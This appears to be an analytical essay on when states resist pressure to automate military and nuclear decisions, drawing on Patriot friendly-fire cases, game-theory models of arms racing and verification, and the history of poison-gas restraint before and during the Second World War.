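# When states resist competitive pressure to automate military and strategic decisions

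## What it means to automate a military decision, and what counts as restraint

Military automation is the transfer of decisions in war from people to machines. It ranges from software that picks out vehicles in satellite pictures to missile batteries that can fire by themselves, and in principle it could extend to the order to launch nuclear weapons. Competitive pressure is the incentive a state has to adopt such a capability when a rival has it or may soon have it. States have sometimes shown restraint, meaning that they held back from weapons they could have had and that would have given them some advantage. As artificial intelligence (AI) takes over more of the work of soldiers and staffs, it matters what made restraint possible in the past and whether the same conditions could keep decisions about force and nuclear use with people.

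*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the United States and other countries have for decades fielded weapons, such as the Phalanx gun on warships and the US Army's Patriot missile battery, that can select and hit targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.

### The decisions a machine can take

Delegation means letting a machine make a decision that a person would otherwise make. The most modest kind is sorting intelligence. Analysts cannot watch every feed from every drone and radar, so software combines the feeds and flags what looks important. This is a form of decision support, in which software sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. Armed forces have begun to field AI decision support, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

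Choosing and attacking a target is different because the machine applies force. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) explains that sensor readings matching a general target profile trigger the strike, so the person who activates the weapon cannot know in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

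Software can also help plan which forces go where in an operation, in what order, and against which targets. *Transcending weapon systems* (ICRC Humanitarian Law and Policy Blog, 2024) explains that this is attractive because commanders now receive more sensor data than they can use unless something processes it quickly. The highest-level decisions are whether to go to war and whether to use nuclear weapons. Seven nuclear-armed states have publicly supported keeping nuclear use under human control, but the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds no agreed definition of what that would require.

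Software that only sorts intelligence still makes part of the targeting decision, because it determines which targets a commander sees. In a submission published by the Asser Institute, Dorsey, Bo, Bode and Schwarz criticize the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons for covering only the weapons and leaving out the decision-support systems now used in targeting.

### One engagement, in, on and out of the loop

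In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery detected a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's computer matched the aircraft's flight path to that of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. This happened partly because the programmed criteria covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq had. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly but received no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery crew's screen now showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

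In this account a human was in the loop, meaning the system could not act until a person chose or approved the action. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode that works this way and an automatic mode, and sources disagree about which one the crews were using in 2003. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the system was believed to be in automatic mode during the friendly-fire incidents, while Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that in some of them a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. For the Tornado, the British inquiry carries more weight because it had witness statements from both American and British personnel, and it describes a crew that launched the missile.

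With the same battery in automatic mode, the track, the symbol on the screen and the minute are the same, but the missile launches unless somebody stops it. The human is on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the human had been out of the loop, nobody could have intervened after switching the system on, and the computer's overly broad criteria alone would have determined whether the missile launched.

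A person could have helped mainly by waiting. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. Outside information would also have helped, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

### When approval is control

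Having a person in the loop did not save the Tornado, and the label alone is little guide to who really decided. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) uses a finer scale with five levels. At the highest level, people deliberate about a specific target before starting an attack. At the second, they choose from a list of targets the program suggests. At the third, they approve a target the program has chosen. At the fourth, they have a limited time to veto an attack, and at the lowest they have no part in it. The paper classes the third level as "on the loop", where most people would say "in", because at machine speed approval becomes a timed veto. The Iranian operator who shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, killing 176 people, had tried to get authorisation but could not get through, and he had about ten seconds to interpret his radar data.

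More time would not always help, because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system even against contrary evidence. People can miss a danger because no alarm sounded, or follow a wrong instruction. The US Army more or less trained its Patriot crews to have this bias. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that operational tests had shown the system misclassifying aircraft, that training courses never covered the problem, and that crews learned drills where they needed judgement. Of 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the 2003 Iraq war, nine hit ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft.

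The other friendly aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, and its loss is in some ways more instructive. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby, because they wanted a second look before anything fired, but they left the system itself in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He did not know that, with the system in automatic mode, readying the launchers was enough to make it fire, and it did.

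Repetition can also make approval meaningless. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that halted so often, with such unhelpful error messages, that its operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, and one of them unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. Armed forces still have a legal motive to keep a person's signature in the process. The ICRC has reminded the United Nations that the law of war requires people, not systems, to judge whether an attack is lawful, and a signature appears to meet that requirement even when the signer has not made the judgment.

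Bode and Watts argue that real control requires operators to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. Arguably, they also need permission to say no. Even then, the outcome can be terrible. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, under great stress, reported a military aircraft descending. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that training sailors to trust their own judgement over the system also carries risks. Keeping humans in control and avoiding mistakes are separate aims, and a state can achieve either without the other.

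### Where the pressure comes from

Speed is the most familiar source of pressure to automate. Iraqi missiles of the types Patriot faced took three to seven minutes to arrive, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, and Hawley judges intercepting a ballistic missile too complex and too brief for direct human participation. A rival's faster missile shortens the time further. For this reason, Gen. Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then responsible for defending the United States against missile attack, called for automating detection and moving people further out of the loop in FedScoop's *AI needs humans ‘on the loop’ not ‘in the loop’*. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) considers the same problem for hypersonic weapons and leaves it unresolved, partly because brittle automation could turn one error into a cascade of failures.

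Large numbers of targets have a similar effect. Bode and Watts cite a Ukrainian officer's estimate that the Russian-made Buk system can engage six targets within 90 seconds, which leaves 15 seconds for each if one person has to consider them in turn. If an enemy can send more drones or missiles than that, human approval becomes the bottleneck in the defence.

Jamming gives states a separate reason to build weapons that can attack without human approval, because a weapon that needs a distant person's permission is useless once the enemy cuts the link. This pressure grows as a rival gets better at electronic warfare, even if the rival automates nothing.

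The fear of losing command in a first strike applies mainly to nuclear weapons. Leaders who think a surprise attack could kill them or cut them off from their forces may doubt that anyone would be left to order retaliation. They can plan for launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. They can also use pre-delegation, giving lower commanders authority in advance to use the weapons if leaders cannot be reached. A machine that retaliates by itself would go a step further, and Cold War planners considered how far to go.

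These pressures do not apply in the same way to air defence and nuclear war. According to the MIT slides, a missile that a Patriot crew lets through might kill thousands, while a mistaken launch might kill fewer than ten. That difference can make a system that leans towards firing look reasonable. But a nuclear launch on a false alarm could start the war that nuclear weapons are supposed to deter, so speed is much less useful.

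### What counts as restraint

A state's lack of a weapon is evidence of restraint only if the state could have acquired it, saw an advantage in it, faced a rival, and still held back. A case that fails any of these conditions provides little evidence about resisting competitive pressure.

Lack of interest in a weapon is most easily mistaken for restraint. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of bullets that leave glass shards in the body, where X-rays cannot find them. These bullets are cruel, but they offer no special military advantage, so armies lose almost nothing by giving them up. Technical failure can also be mistaken for restraint. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, closed a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's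 *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts this among deliberate abandonments. It seems a poor example of restraint, since the agency wanted the machines and could not yet build them.

Delay is harder to rule out, as the Patriot missile system shows. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, the software included an automatic mode, but the Army told crews not to use it because Hawley and others had found it too brittle for ambiguous situations. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles, the semi-automatic mode could not keep up, and crews switched to automatic. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues note, Army guidance made automatic mode the default. An observer in 1990 could have called the original rule restraint, since the Army was holding back a capability with possible uses against the Soviet Union, but the rule had not yet been tested. A limit is much better evidence of restraint if it held when breaking it would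 have given the state an advantage.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a different definition, looking for actors who gave up substantial value because of harms that would not fall directly on themselves. That definition is good for studying ethical motives, but it would exclude a state that holds back out of fear of retaliation, one of the most common reasons for restraint between rivals.

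Motives are difficult to establish. Maas argues in his Verfassungsblog essay that people undercount restraint, because unbuilt weapons get little attention and later observers assume they could never have worked. This is plausible, though it is also easy to overcount restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft, one of his examples, were abandoned because of worries about both risk and cost, and we cannot tell from the cancellation alone which worry would have been enough on its own.

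### Four conditions that may make it possible

*Domestic politics* means the leaders, legislatures, armed services and voters inside a state whose interests and beliefs shape what it builds and uses. They can stop a weapon without a treaty, and Lamberth and Scharre observe that democratic institutions may also hold a state to an agreement for some time after its opponent has broken it. Domestic politics can also push towards automation, as the Army's confidence in Patriot did after 1991.

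*Verification* is any means by which one state checks that another is keeping to a limit. Without it, a government that holds back may suspect that it is the only one doing so. Verification is difficult because of the transparency-security trade-off, in which inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also expose military weaknesses. Limits on delegating decisions to machines are also hard to verify because inspectors would mostly have to check software, and a Patriot battery, for example, looks the same from the outside in automatic and semi-automatic mode.

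A *norm* is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct that influences states even without enforcement. Norms need not favour restraint. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems, studied several shoot-downs in detail, and concluded that decades of use had made a very small human role seem appropriate. They inferred this norm from practice because governments do not state it openly, and the practice might equally reflect necessity. Still, diplomats who want a stronger rule on human control have to contend with established practice.

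*Alliances* are commitments by states to help defend one another. A state that trusts an ally's protection has less need for its own weapon, and the ally can threaten to withdraw that protection if the state builds one. An alliance can also encourage a state to acquire weapons, when a protector wants its partners to field forces fast enough to fight alongside its own.

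## Game models of racing and holding back

How much any of these conditions matters depends on what a state gains by automating and what it loses if only its rival automates. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents these gains and losses as numbers called payoffs. The modeller gives each side a payoff for each outcome, then works out what each side would do if it wanted the highest payoff it could get.

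### The same choice, once and many times

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to automate a military decision, such as when an air defence battery fires. If only one automates, it gets a payoff of 5 because it now reacts faster than its rival, which gets 0. If neither automates, each gets 3. If both automate, each gets 1, because neither is ahead, both have paid for the machines, and any crisis between them moves faster.

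| Payoff to a state that | if its rival refrains | if its rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| refrains | 3 | 0 |
| automates | 5 | 1 |

By automating, a state scores 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival automates. Both states therefore automate and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes one in which a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment while a rival faces the same choice.

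Rivals usually face the choice repeatedly, and then each can punish the other later for automating now. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a government gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. It lies between 0 and 1, and it falls if leaders are impatient or doubt that they will still be in power. Suppose each state refrains until the other automates, and from then on automates for good. Refraining for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint pays at least as well when

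3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This assumes that the rival notices cheating after one round. If cheating stays hidden for four rounds, the cheat collects 5 four times before dropping to 1, and the condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.84. In general, a government must value a payoff that arrives when cheating is detected at half or more of its present worth. The patience this requires depends on the length of a round. If a round is a month, a government needs to value a payoff a year away at only an eighth of its present worth, and nearly any government does. If a round is a year, it must value a payoff four years away at half or more, and a leader who expects to lose office before then may not.

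A state also has to discover its rival's defection while it can still respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges AI agreements on this basis, treating as most stable the version that adds least to a defector's chance of winning the race. Repetition makes restraint possible, but even with patient governments and quick detection, mutual automation also remains stable, because a state that expects its rival to automate has no reason to hold back.

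The time available to respond to a violation can shrink even while both sides comply with an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a follower that secretly restarts can catch up. Catching up would take 12 months at the beginning of the pause and 5.74 months after two years. Deterring a restart therefore takes more monitoring over time, and in Gan's example the cost of that monitoring exceeds the countries' gains from cooperating after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

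Gan's figures describe an illustrative scenario about AI development and are not forecasts for weapons, but the mechanism probably applies to weapons too. An army that keeps a person in the loop while its sensors and software improve could remove that person more quickly each year. A Patriot battery already has an automatic mode, so switching to it takes almost no time.

### When automation can hurt its owner

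The payoffs so far leave out accidents, such as a state shooting down its own aircraft. Let c be the expected loss from accidents for a state that automates. Its payoff is now 5 − c if it automates alone and 1 − c if both states automate, while the payoffs from refraining stay the same.

| Accident cost | Best reply if the rival refrains | Best reply if the rival automates | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
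| c below 1 | automate | automate | prisoner's dilemma |
| c between 1 and 2 | automate | refrain | chicken |
| c above 2 | refrain | refrain | restraint is best regardless |

When c is below 1, states will accept accidents, so warning governments about accidents will not stop them from automating. Accidents do make lasting restraint somewhat easier, because the required discount factor falls to (2 − c)/4, or 0.375 when c is 0.5. But policy has to concentrate on detecting cheating quickly and being able to respond to it.

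When c is 1.5, the two states are playing Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A state that automates alone gets 3.5 and its rival gets 0, but if both automate, each gets −0.5. Each state wants to be the only one to automate, but would hold back if it were sure the other would automate. If neither can tell which will hold back, the game has an equilibrium in which each automates half the time, so both automate a quarter of the time. Direct talks and advance notice of deployments are useful because the worst outcome occurs when both states commit to automating, each believing the other will hold back. A limit on both would still need verification, since each state would gain by being the only one to break it.

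When c exceeds 2, a state should refrain from automating even if its rival automates, and it needs no treaty to do so. It does need an accurate estimate of c, so honest testing and shared accident reports may do more good than inspections. But better engineering lowers c. If c falls from 2.5 to 1.5, the two states go from having no reason to automate to playing a game of chicken. Restraint that depends on machines being unreliable is therefore likely to weaken as AI improves. Restraint also weakens when speed becomes more valuable, as happened when Scud attacks overcame the US Army's reluctance to use Patriot's automatic mode.

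The result also depends on who the accident harms. Suppose automation by one or both states exposes both to the same disaster, such as an accidental nuclear war, and lowers each state's payoff by c. If c is above 2, each state does best by doing what its rival does. Refraining while the rival automates would leave a state slower without removing the danger. Game theorists call this a trust game or stag hunt. Reassurance is more useful here than punishment, since each side would willingly refrain if it were confident that the other would.

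Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find this kind of progression in a model of two states that can race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are closely matched and the harm from losing control seems small, they race. As that harm grows, the race can become a trust game, and when it is greater still, pausing is best for both. In some cases, the leader prefers to pause but the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

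Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is now rising, citing opinion polls and open letters from scientists, but these are fairly weak evidence of what decision-makers think. Superintelligence is also an unusually favourable case for their argument, because they assume that a loss of control would threaten both states, whereas a misfiring air defence battery mostly endangers people flying nearby.

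### Inspections that reveal too much

In the simple game, faster detection always helps. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states then accept so little of it. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain why states make so few agreements, because a state can prove its compliance by letting in enough inspectors. Their explanation is the transparency-security trade-off.

The model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. In each round, the monitoring state either takes a costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a division of whatever the two are disputing. The arming state chooses whether to allow inspections and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can invest in a weapon at cost k, with probability λ of succeeding in that round. A successful investment becomes obvious to everyone, while an unsuccessful one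 is detected with probability τ, which is higher when the arming state allows inspections.

Without a deal, the arming state invests, because new weapons would win it better offers, and the monitoring state either tolerates this or acts. Both courses waste resources. A deal saves an amount S, which the monitoring state can use to reward compliance. If it watches only from outside, with spies and satellites, a deal can hold when

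δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

G is how much better off a cheating state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, which is S multiplied by the chance that the attempt either succeeds, and so reveals itself, or fails and is noticed. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Monitoring has to be better the faster a state could build the weapon and the more the weapon would shift the balance of power.

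Inspectors raise τ, but what they learn also improves the monitoring state's chances in a war. Beyond some level of openness, that state would do better to use this information to attack than to keep the bargain. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected state is no longer safe. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no deal is possible.

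Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, even for a weapon that a state could build very quickly. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see cheating at once and could respond as effectively as it would have without a deal, so agreeing would leave it no worse off. Speed is an obstacle because it calls for closer inspection, which is dangerous. Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources, not this danger.

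In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both states can arm. They add that, without a deal, a state keeps inspectors away to protect its position in a war, not to hide that it is arming, which everybody expects.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their most striking case. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

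Coe and Vaynman conclude that the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war without the trade-off. That is hard to establish because so much else was driving American policy. The case also fits their model imperfectly, since each side in the model knows how much the other has to fear from inspection, but American leaders were largely unaware of Iraq's fears. This suggests that the trade-off can do even more harm than the model implies.

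Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard, so nobody needed inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscripts looked like civilians until a government called them up. Inspectors could have checked both, and had done so in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to let them in. The Admiralty feared that they would find dangerously low stocks of war material. This discovery could have exposed Britain to enemies and would have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

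In the Cold War cases, the trade-off eased. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman argue that the later SALT I talks on similar limits succeeded because satellites could by then count missile silos without anyone entering the other side's territory. Intermediate-range missiles moved around on trucks, so a ban on them required inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty banning these missiles relied on narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

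Another reason the Soviet leadership changed its mind was that it decided its generals were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman treat domestic quarrels over arms control as mostly a result of the trade-off, but here domestic politics seems to have determined how severe the trade-off looked. They also note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how large the races were, but not how often the trade-off, rather than something else, prevented an agreement.

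By these criteria, delegation to machines is nearly the hardest thing to limit. The change is small and quick, resembles ordinary software, and is made inside the weapons that states most want to keep secret. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later developed the point about civilian look-alikes in work on dual-use technology. An inspector who could read a missile battery's firing rules would learn whether a person had to approve each shot, but might also learn which targets the battery would ignore. A method that revealed only whether approval was required, comparable to the sensor used for missiles, would make limits considerably more feasible.

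### Giving up the choice on purpose

A state may also automate to show its rival that it can no longer back down. In chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car wins, because the other driver must now swerve. With c at 1.5 in the game above, a state that commits first gets 3.5, more than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. If both states commit without knowing that the other has done so, each gets −0.5.

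In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) apply this idea, which goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, to nuclear threats. Firing a nuclear weapon at a state that can fire back is close to suicide, so a rival may doubt that any leader would do it. A computer programmed to fire would do so regardless of the consequences. Leaders can bind themselves in other ways, such as making public threats or giving launch authority to officers, but a person still has to decide to launch. The Soviet Perimeter system, for example, would have passed the decision to an officer in a bunker.

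The extreme version is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks the Soviet Union and cannot be switched off. It fails as a deterrent because the Soviets have not yet announced it when a rogue American general orders an attack. A commitment deters only people who know about it, believe it and are able to comply. The machine also has to detect attacks correctly. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each year, the chance of at least one within twenty years would be about 18%.

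A state could also use such a machine offensively, by seizing territory and then threatening automatic nuclear use against anyone who tried to take it back. When Schwartz and Horowitz presented such a scenario to British voters and members of Parliament, they found some, but inconsistent, evidence that automation made the threat more credible. If that is right, a government has a reason to automate even if the machine doesn't make better decisions, because its danger is part of what makes the threat effective. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which leaders on both sides of a border program red lines into drone fleets to show toughness, and the conflict escalates rapidly.

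Automation might make threats credible without taking over the decision to fight. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender that does not yet know how much it will care about a future dispute. The defender commits in advance to a rule that links its later resolve to a visible, slightly burdensome action, such as raising its alert level. An algorithm could carry out the rule, while leaders would still choose whether to fight if challenged. Binding the state to fight can deter more strongly, but some challengers will attack anyway, and the state must then fight even if it would rather concede. Where a state cannot make backing down damaging enough to prevent bluffing, the signalling rule leaves it better off and makes war less likely.

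The proposal has a practical problem because the algorithm has to measure how resolved the government really is, and a government that wanted to bluff would have a strong incentive to feed it false information. Still, the model is useful because it distinguishes automating signals from automating the use of force, which writers on automated deterrence often conflate. A state can automate its signals and keep a human in the loop for the use of force.

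### Whether delegation is an advantage at all

All of these games assume that a state gains something by automating alone. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, doubt this for much of what commanders do. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available data to fill in missing information, and judgment means deciding what is worth achieving and what to sacrifice for it. AI makes prediction easier, which makes judgment more valuable, just as cheaper bread raises demand for butter.

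Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that a machine can replace people where data are plentiful and people can specify in advance what they want. Logistics often meets both conditions, while strategy and command meet neither. Intelligence work has plenty of data but requires difficult judgments, so people and machines have to share it. Automation is risky where the instructions are clear but the data are poor, and their example is targeting errors. The loss of the RAF Tornado fits this well, since the Patriot battery had clear criteria but no transponder reply.

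Enemies also adapt. If an army's AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will try to change the problem, corrupt the data or prolong the war until the army's allies lose patience. A later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022), concludes that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. If this is right, the payoff from automating alone might be well over 3 for supply or missile defence and less than 3 for command. A state that kept people in command would then be acting in its own interest rather than showing restraint.

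Part of this argument is now out of date. In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay could treat nearly every success of AI as a success of prediction, but AI systems now also plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. The points about scarce data and adapting enemies remain more convincing, because great powers seldom fight each other and AI systems cannot train on data from future wars.

The stronger reply is that a worse decision can win if it comes first, because good judgment doesn't help a commander whose base has already been hit. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that autonomy is valuable when decisions must be fast or communications have failed. It adds that these are the conditions in which current AI is most fragile, operators trust it most readily and nobody is in a position to stop it. In the game's terms, the gain from automating and the accident cost c rise together, so an argument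 for or against automating that considers only one of them is weak.

Speed can also remove human judgment without anyone choosing to delegate it. War on the Rocks (2026) describes targeting software that filters out the alternatives and shows a commander a single best target. The article proposes requiring such systems to present competing hypotheses, even if this slows decisions. An armed force under competitive pressure will be reluctant to accept that delay. Goldfarb and Lindsay give good reasons to think human judgment is valuable in war, but a state can still lose that judgment by hurrying.

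### Where the payoffs come from

Models can show which conditions matter, such as how quickly a rival detects cheating or who suffers from an accident. They cannot provide the real payoffs, and small differences in these can change which game the states are playing. If the payoff for automating alone were 2.9 instead of 5, the original prisoner's dilemma would become a trust game.

Restraint is also harder to sustain when governments want to do better than their rivals rather than just do well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a payoff equal to its own capability minus ψ times its opponent's, where ψ measures rivalry, and concludes that countries will cut safety to the minimum. That conclusion is almost built in, since the formula has no term for accidents. If ψ is applied to the original payoffs instead, the discount factor needed for lasting restraint becomes (2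 + 3ψ)/(4 + ψ), which is 0.5 with no rivalry, about 0.78 when ψ is 0.5, and 1 when ψ is 1. At that point no degree of patience is enough, because the governments care only about the gap between them, which is the same whether both hold back or both automate.

The payoffs should also include any change in the likelihood of war. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances, lowering the economic cost of fighting or increasing the political benefits, though none of these effects is certain. These effects would raise the payoff from automating for a state that wants to attack, but would lower the payoff from mutual automation below 1 for two states that mainly want to avoid a war.

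Governments act on the payoffs they expect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out a framework in which the risks that states will take in bringing AI into nuclear forces depend on both the pace of AI progress and beliefs about that pace. Researchers have little to check such beliefs against. *Threat models for AI-enabled crisis instability*, a 2026 grant proposal for models of escalation driven by delegation, sets aside about 30% of the working time for producing the measurements the models need, because they are not readily available.

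## Weapons states agreed not to use: gas, germs and blinding lasers

Models of restraint depend on payoffs that nobody can measure directly, but governments have left records of how useful they thought some weapons were and why they held back. Poison gas, germ weapons and blinding lasers are useful cases because major powers had or nearly had each of them and agreed not to use them. Their reasons differed for each weapon, and horror was never the only one.

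### Gas before 1939

In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, although nobody had yet made one. In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Price and Tannenwald argue that delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban was unimportant. The ban failed within a year of the start of the First World War.

At the start of the First World War, France used tear-gas grenades, but the gas dispersed in the open air without effect. Germany then hurried to develop its own gas. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, attribute this partly to fear that France would develop such weapons first, which false American newspaper reports of a French poison-gas shell may have strengthened. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas to the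 Allied lines, where it killed or injured about 6,000 French soldiers. Germany argued that the Hague ban covered only gas fired in projectiles. Britain retaliated with chlorine a few months later, and some of it blew back over British troops.

By the end of the war the armies had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas caused nearly 1.3 million military casualties but killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, because few troops with protective gear died from it. Armies had therefore learned between 1915 and 1918 that gas made fighting more miserable for everybody but did little to decide the outcome.

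The public feared gas much more than those figures suggest. Price and Tannenwald attribute this partly to the chemical industry and the armies' gas departments, which exaggerated the danger to win tariffs and budgets and so helped campaigners for a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, with limits only on its use against cities and civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban anyway. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war.

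The protocol let states keep making and storing gas. Lamberth and Scharre note that Britain, France and the Soviet Union also declared that it would stop binding them once another country broke it. In effect, they had promised only not to use gas first. The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975.

### Why the armies held back in the Second World War

All the major powers had gas in the Second World War, and several leaders wanted to use it. Germany murdered people in gas chambers while its army kept gas off the battlefield, and Japan used gas against China, which had none to use in return. In ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), a military historian recalls learning at school that nations became too moral for gas after 1918, but that explanation does not fit this record well. Scholars mostly attribute the restraint in Europe to military unreadiness, fear of retaliation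 and the prohibition itself. The importance of each changed as the war went on.

Unreadiness explains states' restraint in using gas best at the start of the Second World War. *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), records that the United States had only about 640 tons of mustard gas in June 1940. American planners in 1945 thought that sixty days of retaliation during an invasion of Japan would take 10,000 to 15,000 tons of agent, and that starting a gas war would take about four times as much. Germany had more gas than Britain in 1939, but it kept much of it in bulk rather than in shells or bombs, and its army lacked the protective equipment to begin gas warfare in Poland or France.

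A shortage of gas does not necessarily stop a desperate government from using it, and Britain planned to do so if Germany invaded during the Second World War. By the end of the war, the United States had about 135,000 tons of gas and Germany perhaps 70,000, so something other than a shortage must have kept them from using it.

The restraint came mainly from fear of retaliation. In a broadcast on 10 May 1942, Churchill warned that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would treat it as an attack on itself and gas military targets across Germany (quoted in von Hippel, 2022). In April 1943, after hearing a rumour of German plans, he sent Stalin a telegram offering to repeat the warning (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). Because of the alliance, Germany risked retaliation by British bombers as well as any the Soviet Union could carry out itself.

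Hitler took the threat seriously, partly because of a mistake. German chemists had discovered tabun, a nerve agent that kills in tiny amounts, and the Allies had nothing like it. When Hitler pointed out this monopoly at a meeting in May 1943, Otto Ambros, a chemist at the firm I. G. Farben, told him that the Allies knew of tabun too and could make more of it. Von Hippel suggests that Ambros was misled by a gap in American scientific journals, where censors were blocking papers on the insecticide DDT, not nerve agents. Germany may therefore have held back in 1943 partly out of fear of a weapon the Allies did not have. A similar fear, of a French weapon that did not exist, was part of the reason it had used gas in 1915.

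By late 1944 some Nazi leaders cared much less about retaliation. According to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, Goebbels, Bormann and Robert Ley pressed for the use of nerve gas. Hitler suggested at a conference that gas might stop the Soviet advance, but nobody there agreed and he dropped the subject. Speer also said that he had diverted raw materials from the gas factories. He said this while on trial at Nuremberg, and although German gas production did fall towards the end of 1944, Allied bombing could also explain the fall.

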